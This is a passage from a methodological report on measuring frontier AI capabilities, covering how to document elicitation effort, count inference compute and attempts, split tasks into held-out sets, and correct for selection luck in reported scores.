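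A report can record subject knowledge fairly easily by giving the experts' fields and the hours each expert worked. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products, sorts attackers' expertise into levels. For knowledge of the model family, a report could say which earlier models from the same developer the team had tested, how long it had used this one, and which model it first wrote the prompts for. Skill at agent engineering is harder to describe by credentials. The results of the team's earlier agents are better evidence, although ReAct&Plan shows how poorly such results can carry over to new tasks.

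All of this describes the people, but readers also want to know about the work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that evaluators document the elicitation process and have independent reviewers examine the report and the transcripts of individual runs. A reviewer could count the failures that the team could still have fixed easily when it stopped. A high count would suggest poor elicitation, however qualified the team was. A low count is weaker evidence of good elicitation, because the reviewer may miss the same better scaffold that the team missed.

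### Do stronger models make skill less important?

If a model can work out what a badly worded prompt means, the skill of the person who writes it shouldn't matter much. Palisade's Claude Code entry supports this. It was an off-the-shelf agent with some added prompts, and at the first event it did as well as a scaffold that took 500 hours. Small changes in wording also appear to have little effect. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) found almost no overall difference between asking politely and giving an order. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), minor variations of a prompt gave about the same results as the original.

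Larger changes still mattered in both studies. In the first, leaving out the formatting instructions lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The stronger model lost less, which is consistent with the argument, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. In the second study, telling the model that it was the most creative person raised originality on average, but the variance between models was three times as high as with the plain prompt. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tried 17 prompts on the same thermodynamics questions and got average accuracies from 0.36 to 0.54. The measured noise between runs would by itself produce a range of about 0.1, so a good part of the observed range probably reflects real differences between the prompts.

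The problem persists in newer models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six models on advice about giving up smoking, using a prompt meant to make answers more consistent across different kinds of user. The prompt worked on most measures for most models. With Grok 4.3, it narrowed the gap between age groups but also reduced the total number of facts, apparently because the model compressed its long, detailed answers. An evaluator who checked only the intended effect would have missed the drop in facts.

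These studies mostly concern prompts for single answers, and better models may well make skill at writing such prompts less valuable. They provide little evidence about agent engineering, where a strong model can't always make up for a missing connection or a limit that is too low. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 19 of 20 challenges and then, within two weeks, only 5 of 62. The drop was mainly because its scaffold wasn't built to reach other machines.

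## How should inference compute be counted?

Most of the effort in the final test is the model's computation, which the software usually records. Evaluators report this inference compute as tokens per trajectory (one complete attempt at a task), attempts per task, a reasoning-effort setting, elapsed time or, occasionally, floating-point operations. These figures are more precise than engineer-hours, but two teams can report the same figure after giving a model very different amounts of computation and help.

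### What a token count leaves out

An agent's token count depends heavily on whether the team includes text that the model reads more than once. At each step, the scaffold normally sends the model the whole history so far. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 100,000 at the last, so in total it reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens,

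of which only 100,000 are new. Many providers cache input, which means that they store the results of processing a text so that the model can reread it with much less computation. One team could honestly report 5 million tokens for this run and another 100,000.

Rereading also makes it hard to convert turns (each one a reply from the model and the action that follows) into tokens. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many tokens agents had used when they reached the turn limits that other evaluators set for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Fifty turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million, which is 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns. If every turn added the same amount of text, rereading alone would produce about a 25-fold increase.

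Some limits apply only to output tokens, the ones the model writes. McFadyen and colleagues treated the published output limits for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and the medical benchmark HealthBench, 64,000 and 16,000 tokens respectively, as limits on total tokens. This makes little difference when a model answers one short question, but an agent that searches through files may read far more than it writes.

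Tokens also differ between models, because each model family has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If a log file is 1 million tokens for one model and 1.3 million for another, a budget of 10 million tokens lets the first model read the file ten times and the second fewer than eight times.

Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps in a computation, would account for differences in both tokenisers and model size. Processing a token takes roughly two FLOPs for each parameter the model uses on it. Ten million tokens take about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs on a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token, and ten times as many on one that uses 200 billion. This estimate ignores caching and the extra work of handling long texts. Outside evaluators often can't make it because many developers don't publish the size of their models.

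An exact count of inference FLOP would still leave out the compute used in training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. In its data, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same score, though the ratio varies between tasks.

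Other models and paid services may also contribute to a result. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers to HLE and HealthBench, and the token budgets exclude the tokens it used. This is reasonable if the grader only marks a finished answer. If the evaluators tell the tested model the verdict and let it try again, the grader's tokens are part of the elicitation. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that paid web searches and domain look-ups added materially to the cost of several runs on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. The best-scoring model on that test used roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek runs, so a high token count is not a sign of a good result.

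Finally, a reader needs to know both the compute budget and the amount used, because many runs use much less than their budget. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) studied repeated runs of the same coding agent with the same model. Runs that used more of their budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The paper cautions that forcing a run to use more might not help, since an agent may continue because its search is already going well. Low use didn't mean that the agent had given up, since all 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still carried out all 40 of the experiments that counted, using methods that needed less compute.

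### Effort settings and time limits

Many providers let users set how much a model reasons before it replies, with labels such as "low" and "high". These labels don't specify an amount of reasoning, and they don't match between providers. McFadyen and colleagues used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. They also allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply, separately from the budget for the whole trajectory. Under that limit, an agent that takes 250 turns could use up to 4 million reasoning tokens, while a model that answers once could use only 16,000. The effort setting is worth reporting because others need it to repeat the test, but they can't work out from it how much computation took place.

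Elapsed time depends on the speed of the provider's servers as well as the model. TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out on a command line, has time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that these limits correspond to between about 1 million and 7.3 million tokens. On a faster server, the same model would use more tokens within the time limit, and its score might rise.

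Time limits within a run matter too. The AISI researchers stopped any tool call that ran longer than 180 seconds, so a model with millions of tokens left couldn't run a ten-minute password search in one call. They gave the model 90 minutes for each reply and reran every trajectory that hit this limit, so that a run wouldn't count as a failure because of a slow server.

### Attempts, and who picks the right one

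If every attempt at a task has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a p = 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k = 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a report gives the 64% but not the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the model usually succeeds on a single attempt or almost always fails.

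A reader can't use this formula to convert one benchmark score into another, because p varies between tasks. If a model has a 5% chance on each of 100 tasks, it should solve about 64 of them within 20 attempts. If it always solves five tasks and never solves the other 95, its average is also 5%, but it will still solve only five within 20 attempts.

Evaluators therefore estimate pass@k separately for each task. If c out of n recorded attempts succeeded, the standard estimate is

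1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%, because half of all possible groups of five attempts include the successful one.

A task counts as solved under pass@k if any of the k attempts succeeds, even if the user couldn't have told which one. This hardly matters on a hacking task, since the attacker finds out whether the break-in worked. On a medical question, somebody has to choose among 20 answers. When a person or program picks one of N answers, evaluators call the method best-of-N, and the result depends on how good the selector is. In the 5% example, a selector that finds a correct answer 70% of the time when there is one would reach about 45%. Choosing at random would give 5%, the same as a single attempt, despite using 20 times the tokens.

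Selectors do fall short in practice. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), quoted in a July note by METR (2026) on measuring agents' ability, found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. But without an automatic way to check answers, common selection methods such as majority voting levelled off after several hundred attempts.

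A judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers causes the opposite problem, because each attempt gives it another chance to make that mistake. If the judge accepts 1% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, a model that never finds the right answer will be credited with solving 18% of tasks within 20 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues checked their judge on HLE against two stronger models and found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, ten attempts would inflate the score by at most about 0.5 percentage points.

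### Twelve models under generous limits

The AISI study set out to measure how much budgets and other test rules matter. Its main design covers six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and five benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are described above, and the fifth is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Each model attempted every task ten times, for nearly 24,000 trajectories in total. The study also includes earlier AISI results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and from The Last Ones, the simulated network, with up to 100 million. Altogether, the study includes 12 models and seven benchmarks, though no benchmark was run on all 12 models.

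All six models in the main design used the same simple scaffold, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per trajectory. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace earlier turns, a process called context compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers per trajectory, and after each one it received a prompt to refine the answer or try something quite different. The run ended if the judge found that three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

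In half the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned, and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. In the other half, they gave the model the same neutral acknowledgement whether its answer was right or wrong.

The table shows three gains, averaged over models. The larger-budget column compares the budget other evaluators typically use, or the top of the range, with the study's cap. The resubmission column compares the first submission with the best result after any number of submissions. The last column compares one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that share the same total budget.

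| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmission | Gain from splitting into ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
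| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

Gains are in percentage points, except the larger-budget gain on HealthBench, which is in points on that benchmark's own scale. For the last two columns, the researchers converted HealthBench scores into passes and failures. The larger-budget gains on FrontierMath and HLE varied a lot, with margins of about 11 and 10 points respectively, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

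The gains on the programming benchmarks are small partly because of the starting point. Other evaluators already allow millions of tokens on these tasks, so the study's caps add relatively little. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up to the study, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that performance on the same two benchmarks rose about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Both descriptions are correct, but they give different impressions of how much tokens matter in programming.

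### One long run or ten short ones

Suppose two teams each allow 10 million tokens per task. One team makes a single attempt, while the other makes ten attempts of 1 million tokens each. If a task takes at least 3 million tokens, all ten short attempts will fail. If it takes 200,000 tokens and a lucky first idea, the team with ten attempts has a large advantage.

The AISI results fit this pattern. On HLE, where models answer questions without tools, splitting the budget across ten attempts beat spending it on one once the total reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent has to find its way around a large program, this took 23 to 30 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A rule that favours short attempts may therefore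 understate a new model's progress over an old one.

The 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably too high because the judge's scores were noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Pass@10 counts a question as passed if any of ten attempts clears the pass mark, which was 0.38, so one upward error can be enough for a pass. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors are symmetric and so cancel out, but that applies to an average, not to pass@10. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, an answer with a true score of 0.30 would pass about 37% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 99% of the time. In practice, errors tended to cluster on the same questions, which reduces this effect by an unknown amount.

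With enough tokens, long runs may lose their advantage over independent attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with up to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. Keeping the best of many independent, equally good attempts gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of the larger set will beat the best of the smaller set ten times out of eleven. An agent can exceed this rate by building on its earlier work. In these tests, the agents' solutions kept improving, but their gains per tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then declined.

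### Hidden help from feedback

Token counts don't capture feedback on whether an answer is correct, which can be a large part of the elicitation. On HLE, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. The other three benchmarks showed no significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

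The researchers had removed HLE's multiple-choice questions because a model that is told whether each guess is right can try the options one by one. On a question with five options, it would be certain to succeed by the fifth guess.

Such feedback is fair if a real user would also have it. A programmer can run the code, and an attacker can see whether a server has let them in. But a person asking for advice on an open-ended scientific problem usually has no one to confirm which answer is right. A score that relied on such confirmation would overstate how useful the model is to that person.

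The models also got some help in the runs without feedback, because the study counted a trajectory as successful if any of its submissions was correct. The models did not have to pick out the right answer themselves. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

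A token count alone would leave out the feedback, the number of submissions and the rule for choosing among them. It would also leave out compaction, which let models keep working after they had filled their context window, and the rule that ended repetitive runs. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended because the model repeated itself, and none used up its 10 million tokens. The limit of 10 million tokens per attempt therefore greatly overstates the computation in those runs.

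McFadyen and colleagues also looked at 61 model announcements, papers and leaderboards covering the same benchmarks. Of these, 42 didn't state a token limit and 28 didn't state how many submissions were allowed. Some may have had no limit to report, but a reader couldn't tell.

### How the budget changes the conclusion

AISI's follow-up estimates time horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks, defined as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models' time horizon is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. A policymaker might reasonably treat a model that can do two hours of an expert's hacking work differently from one that can do more than a working day's worth.

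The token budget also affects the estimated speed of progress. For models released over the preceding year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If time horizons grow exponentially, this makes the doubling time about 38% shorter. Newer models make better use of large budgets, so a low limit reduces their measured performance more than that of older models.

AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would need about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A low token budget cuts off the long tasks that determine a model's time horizon.

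The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in AISI's suite in May 2026 took 12 hours, so the estimate is probably longer than any task the models attempted. AISI had kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon. A low limit can therefore be useful for ranking models even though it understates what they can do.

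Larger token budgets help on hacking tasks but made little difference on HealthBench. All six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and the next 10 million added about 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can by running code or testing an exploit. It's also possible that the scaffold doesn't suit medical questions or that the judge can't detect further improvement.

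### Reporting a curve instead of one number

AISI recommends that evaluators report performance as a curve of score against compute budget. Noam Brown (2026) made the same proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML. He argued that single scores obscure trends in both capability and safety, and that developers' policies on dangerous abilities should account for realistic high-compute use. In its note, METR considers one score at a reasonable budget enough if the curve is nearly flat. If the curve keeps rising, METR suggests reporting how fast it rises.

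A curve needn't take more runs than a single score at the largest budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each trajectory had used when it first reached its best result. The curve at 1 million tokens then shows the best results reached by that point, even if the runs continued to 10 million.

This shortcut assumes that an agent would behave the same way under a smaller budget. METR points out that a person who has a week to work chooses a different strategy from one who has a day, and it recommends telling agents their budget in advance. METR doesn't know how large the effect is. An agent told that it had only 1 million tokens might do better than the curve suggests because it would choose a faster approach.

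A curve of this kind also can't go down, since a trajectory keeps its best result, but real performance sometimes does. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes a task on estimating redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects in space. The task is scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The scores of agents with no additional information about the task fell from −0.43 on a short budget to −0.71 on a long one, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. The scores of agents with some information improved from −0.61 to −0.38. A curve based on final answers would be more realistic for a user who can't tell a good intermediate answer from a bad final one.

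AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" to decide where a curve may stop. This means raising the budget until the model stops reaching harder tasks, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that ended too early. McFadyen and colleagues use a similar check, based on the growth between half the cap and the full cap. If a score rises from 50% at 5 million tokens to 51% at 10 million, growth is 1/log₁₀2, or about 3.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth below 1 point per tenfold increase weak. By this standard, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the cap.

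MIRI found that performance levelled off as budgets increased in models from every release period it examined, but the largest useful budget grew over time, so evaluators would have to find it again for each generation. Some tasks may have no such budget. In *When Agents Slow Down*, solutions were still improving at 100 million tokens. When a task has no best possible answer, as with making a program faster, an evaluator may have to choose a budget for some other reason, such as what an attacker could afford.

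The main objection to all this is cost. In earlier work with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 50% to 70% takes 16 times as many tokens. A test with 100 tasks, five attempts per task and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt could use 25 billion tokens. But AISI's runs at that limit cost about $10 on average, so 500 runs would cost about $5,000, which many organisations can afford. The objection is stronger for tests such as MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing software and one recent model used up to a billion tokens.

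Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish, falls as more of them succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants many successes cheaply. It is too low for estimating what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker who needs only one break-in may be willing to pay well above that minimum.

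Evaluators can also save money by repeating tests fewer times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, and requires more data when success is very rare. In AISI's trials, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the score estimates. Those trials used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, which consist of questions rather than long agent tasks. Savings would be smaller for a test with few planned repeats. The tool reduces only the number of runs, so an evaluator who wants to know what happens at 50 million tokens still has to run some of them to that length.

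## What does a count of iterations tell a reader?

An iteration is one cycle of changing the elicitation set-up, testing it and looking at the result. The engineer in the earlier example completed ten iterations in 70 hours of tuning. A reader learns from the number of iterations how many chances a team had to correct its mistakes and how many it had to get a high score by luck. The number is a poor guide to how much work each change took.

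### What counts as one

A team that reports 20 iterations may have changed one word of the prompt 20 times in an afternoon, or built 20 scaffolds over several months. If an engineer rewrites the prompt and raises the turn limit before the next run, that counts as one iteration, but testing the two changes separately would count as two. A run that crashes after three tasks may or may not count. The number also doesn't show how many tasks the team used for each test, and a test on 30 tasks costs about ten times as much as a test on three.

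Automatic tools give exact counts, but one iteration could be an edited paragraph or a modified scaffold. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt optimiser, also called GEPA, in which a language model reads transcripts of recent attempts, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) applied GEPA to two coding agents. On a banking benchmark, it mostly edited the instructions for one agent and alternated between instructions and a written skill for the other. On a set of command-line tasks, the whole agent was open to revision, and one of the winning versions included changes to the code that executes commands.

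In its July 2026 best-practice guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document what they changed in each iteration, why they changed it, and what effect it had. This record would resolve most of the ambiguity in a count of iterations.

### Working through the causes of failure

METR's 2024 guidelines organise development around causes of failure instead of a number of iterations. The team starts with basic elicitation, runs the agent on the development set, and classifies each failure as "spurious", "real" or "tradeoff".

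Suppose an agent fails 20 of 30 development tasks. In eight of them, it stops to ask for clarification, although nobody is there to answer. In five, its browsing tool can't read a particular website. In four, it loses track of information from earlier in the task. The remaining three failures have unrelated causes.

The requests for clarification are spurious failures, because one sentence in the prompt should stop them on every task. METR gives some signs of such bad habits: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct them, GPT-4 could learn to identify them, and the model repeatedly errs in the same direction. The team has to fix or patch over all spurious failures.

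The browsing failures are trade-offs, because special code for one website may not help with others. The team can improve the browser without tailoring it to the development tasks, or patch over such failures both here and in the final test. The memory failures are real, and the team has to make a good-faith effort to reduce them, for example by changing how the scaffold stores earlier steps.

The team then reruns the development set and repeats the process. It may stop when it has addressed all the spurious failures and every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, it may stop after addressing the top five causes.

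Addressing five causes of failure could take a team five iterations or 50. The rule also depends on how the team groups its failures, since "loses track of information" could count as one cause or three. And an honest attempt to fix a real failure counts as addressing it, even if the attempt doesn't work.

After that, the team runs the held-out set, which METR calls the test set. The team may still repair spurious failures or count those runs as successes, and it may do the same for any other type of failure it decided during development to patch over. All other failures count as failures. The guidelines are inconsistent about real failures. Under their summary, evaluators should not correct these at test time, but under their step-by-step list, a team may decide in advance to patch over them.

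With these repairs, the final score includes the benefit of elicitation that the team hasn't carried out. METR intends this, because it wants to estimate what a moderate effort could achieve without requiring evaluators to do all the work first. If an agent solves 40 of 100 test tasks and the team counts another 15 runs as successes, the score rises from 40% to 55% with no extra iterations. A reader who knows the number of iterations but not the number of repaired runs could easily misjudge how the team reached that score.

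An outside reviewer can check the failures that remain. For each one, the transcript and the team's notes should show an acceptable reason for leaving it unfixed, such as that it never appeared during development or the team tried to fix it and couldn't. METR also treats a development score well above the test score as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the team has fitted the set-up to the particular tasks it tuned on. It suggests also testing a less heavily tuned version of the agent to see whether the tuning is lowering the test score.

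### How luck raises the best score

A gap between the two scores can also arise from ordinary selection. Suppose a team tries 20 set-ups on 50 development tasks, and every set-up has the same true success rate of 30%. If the results are independent, the standard error of each score is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

Some set-ups will score 24% and others 36%, and the team keeps the best. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the winner is therefore about

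30 + 1.87 × 6.5 ≈ 42%.

The team would see an improvement of 12 points, all of it luck.

| Equally good set-ups tried | Expected best score on 50 tasks | Expected best score on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 34% | 32% |
| 5 | 38% | 34% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% |
| 20 | 42% | 36% |
| 100 | 46% | 38% |

The gain grows slowly with the number of set-ups, so a rough count is enough to judge how much luck could have contributed. Going from 20 set-ups to 25 adds less than a point. The difference between five set-ups and 100 matters much more, and so does the number of tasks, since using four times as many tasks halves the gain.

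METR concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce large gains within a week. But on 50 tasks, the best of 100 worthless strategies would also appear to gain about 16 points by chance. The team would need to test its best strategy on fresh tasks to tell whether the gain was real.

Assuming independence probably makes these figures too high, because some tasks are easy or hard under every set-up. Suppose the model always solves 10 of the 50 tasks, never solves 30, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 10. Its true rate is still 30%, but the standard error falls to 3.2 points, and the expected highest of 20 scores falls to about 36%.

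Real set-ups also differ in quality, and teams iterate to find a better one. If the true success rates of 20 set-ups vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer on the 50 development tasks will score about 45% on them. Its expected score on fresh tasks is about 36%, so 6 of the 15 points gained are a real improvement, and the team was right to keep searching. A reader couldn't tell from the number of iterations alone how much of the gain was real and how much was luck.

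### What a held-out set costs

Testing the winning set-up on a held-out set removes the part of its score due to luck, because the team chose the set-up before seeing those tasks. With 20 equally good set-ups, the expected score goes back to 30%.

This protection weakens each time the team reuses the held-out set. If the team runs its five best set-ups on 50 held-out tasks and reports the highest score, luck raises the expected result to 38% again. A similar bias arises when a team gets a disappointing held-out score, adjusts the prompt and tries again. Reuse can also cause problems across models. METR's procedure has evaluators read the failed test runs, so a team that uses the same test set for the next model already knows something about the tasks. A reader therefore needs to know how many times the team has run the held-out set as well as the development set.

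The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing a benchmark's items into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators use an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items to try things by hand and get a first impression of the model. They use a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, to choose prompts and other settings. The remaining 20–30% are the evaluation set, which evaluators shouldn't look at during tuning. A footnote calls these percentages a rule of thumb. The absolute number of items for exploring and tuning is typically what matters, so a very large benchmark doesn't need 70% of its items for tuning.

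With 100 tasks, a team following this advice might use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. At a true rate of 30%, the standard error is 9.4 points on 24 tasks, compared with 4.6 on all 100. The two teams from the first section reported 38% and 51% on 100 tasks. If each had held out 24 tasks and got the same percentages on them, the standard error of the difference would be about 14 points, and their 13-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

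The problem is worse for small sets of tasks. If a team has 50 tasks and holds out 12, the standard error is 13 points. The team has removed an expected error of up to 12 points in a known direction and accepted a random error of about the same size. The guidance is written for automated tests of models rather than agents, although it says many of its practices apply to both. Agent tasks take longer to build and run, so evaluators are more likely to have too few to split.

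The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises using a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. By a simpler calculation, an evaluation set needs 84 tasks to get a standard error of 5 percentage points when the true rate is 30%. If the evaluation set is a quarter of all the tasks, the team needs 336 in total.

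A team with fewer tasks could tune on a different benchmark and keep all of its own tasks for the final run, though the tuning may then suit the wrong kind of task. It could also divide its tasks into five groups, tune on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been used for testing. This rotation works better with an automatic optimiser, which can start afresh each time, than with an engineer, who can't forget the transcripts they read in earlier rounds.

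### The precedent in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have faced the same problem with hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training a model, such as the size of each adjustment during training. A method can look better simply because its inventors tried more settings. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the best score one should expect on the development data after each number of trials. If V is the score of one randomly chosen setting, and the trials are independent, then

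P(best of n trials ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ.

Researchers can estimate the curve from the trials they have already run, so it costs them no further experiments.

Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials of logistic regression and 50 of a neural network on a text sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network did better with more. An evaluator who compares two models after five iterations each could likewise rank them differently from one who allows 50.

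The same method gives a rough estimate of effort that a paper did not report. For one published result on reading comprehension, Dodge and colleagues needed about 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, before the expected best score matched the published one. They inferred that the original researchers had relied on unreported experience, unreported extensive tuning, or both. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials.

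Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the proposed estimate is too low on average, because it treats the recorded scores as if the same trial could be drawn twice. With three scores of 30, 40 and 50, the expected best of two is 44.4 if repeats are allowed and 46.7 if they aren't. Excluding repeats makes the estimate unbiased, and uses the same counting of groups as the standard estimate of pass@k. Tang's group also simulated the usual way of putting error bars on such curves, which is to resample the recorded scores. With 50 recorded trials, the 95% intervals for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

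Both methods assume independent trials, as in a random search. Elicitation rarely works that way, because each change depends on the last result. Dodge and colleagues call manual search the least reproducible way of choosing settings, because different people make different decisions. They also doubt that equal numbers of trials make a comparison fair, because past experience with a familiar model may already have narrowed the options. A count of three iterations has the same problem if the team started from a prompt it wrote for last year's model.

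A team can still plot its development score after each iteration it carried out. A curve that has been flat for ten iterations suggests that more changes of the same kind would add little. But the curve describes only one team's sequence of changes, and another team might have started with a different scaffold.

### Variants that nobody reported

Selection can distort results even when the test keeps receiving new questions. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, and they disclosed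 this.

Two identical copies of one model, submitted to measure the role of luck, scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. A company could have published the higher score without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and that gap may reflect both luck and a difference in quality.

The size of the advantage from testing many versions is less certain. In the main account of their simulation, Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing 20 versions at about 50 points, which is inconsistent with the figure in their summary of about 100 points for only 10. There is certainly some advantage, because the expected maximum of several noisy scores is always higher than the expected value of one.

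Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. For elicitation, the first rule would mean publishing the development scores of set-ups that a team discarded. Some evaluators already collect this information. AISI has its researchers share both negative and positive results internally, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

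### How prompt optimisers count

Automatic optimisers record everything they try, so their developers can report effort more exactly than a team working by hand. Those developers use different units, however. Agrawal and colleagues count rollouts, each of which is one run of the system on one task plus the scoring of the result.

The number of rollouts in one iteration of GEPA, a prompt optimiser, can vary widely. GEPA picks an existing prompt, runs it on a small batch of training tasks, rewrites it, and runs the new version on the same batch. If the new version does better, GEPA also tests it on the whole validation set, which it uses to choose among prompts. Otherwise, the iteration ends. With batches of three tasks and a validation set of 300, an iteration would take 306 rollouts if the new version did better on the batch and 6 if it didn't.

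In the experiments with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA's total budget ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per benchmark. The comparison method, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's parameters, had 24,000. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation. It reached its best performance after 79 to 737 rollouts on the training tasks, from which the optimiser learns what to change.

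Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning. That ratio matches IFBench, a test of following instructions, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Its full budget on that benchmark was 3,593 rollouts, about 7 times fewer than reinforcement learning used. The count of 678 measures how quickly the search succeeded, but the effort it took was the full budget, since nobody could know at rollout 678 that no better prompt would follow.

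*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a GEPA run on a scheduling problem in iterations. The run was capped at 200 iterations, and the best result came at iteration 68. In *KISS Sorcar* (2026), an agent following GEPA's method must continue until three consecutive "rollouts" have brought no improvement in accuracy and recall. Both metrics are averages over many cases, so "rollout" probably means a whole round of testing there.

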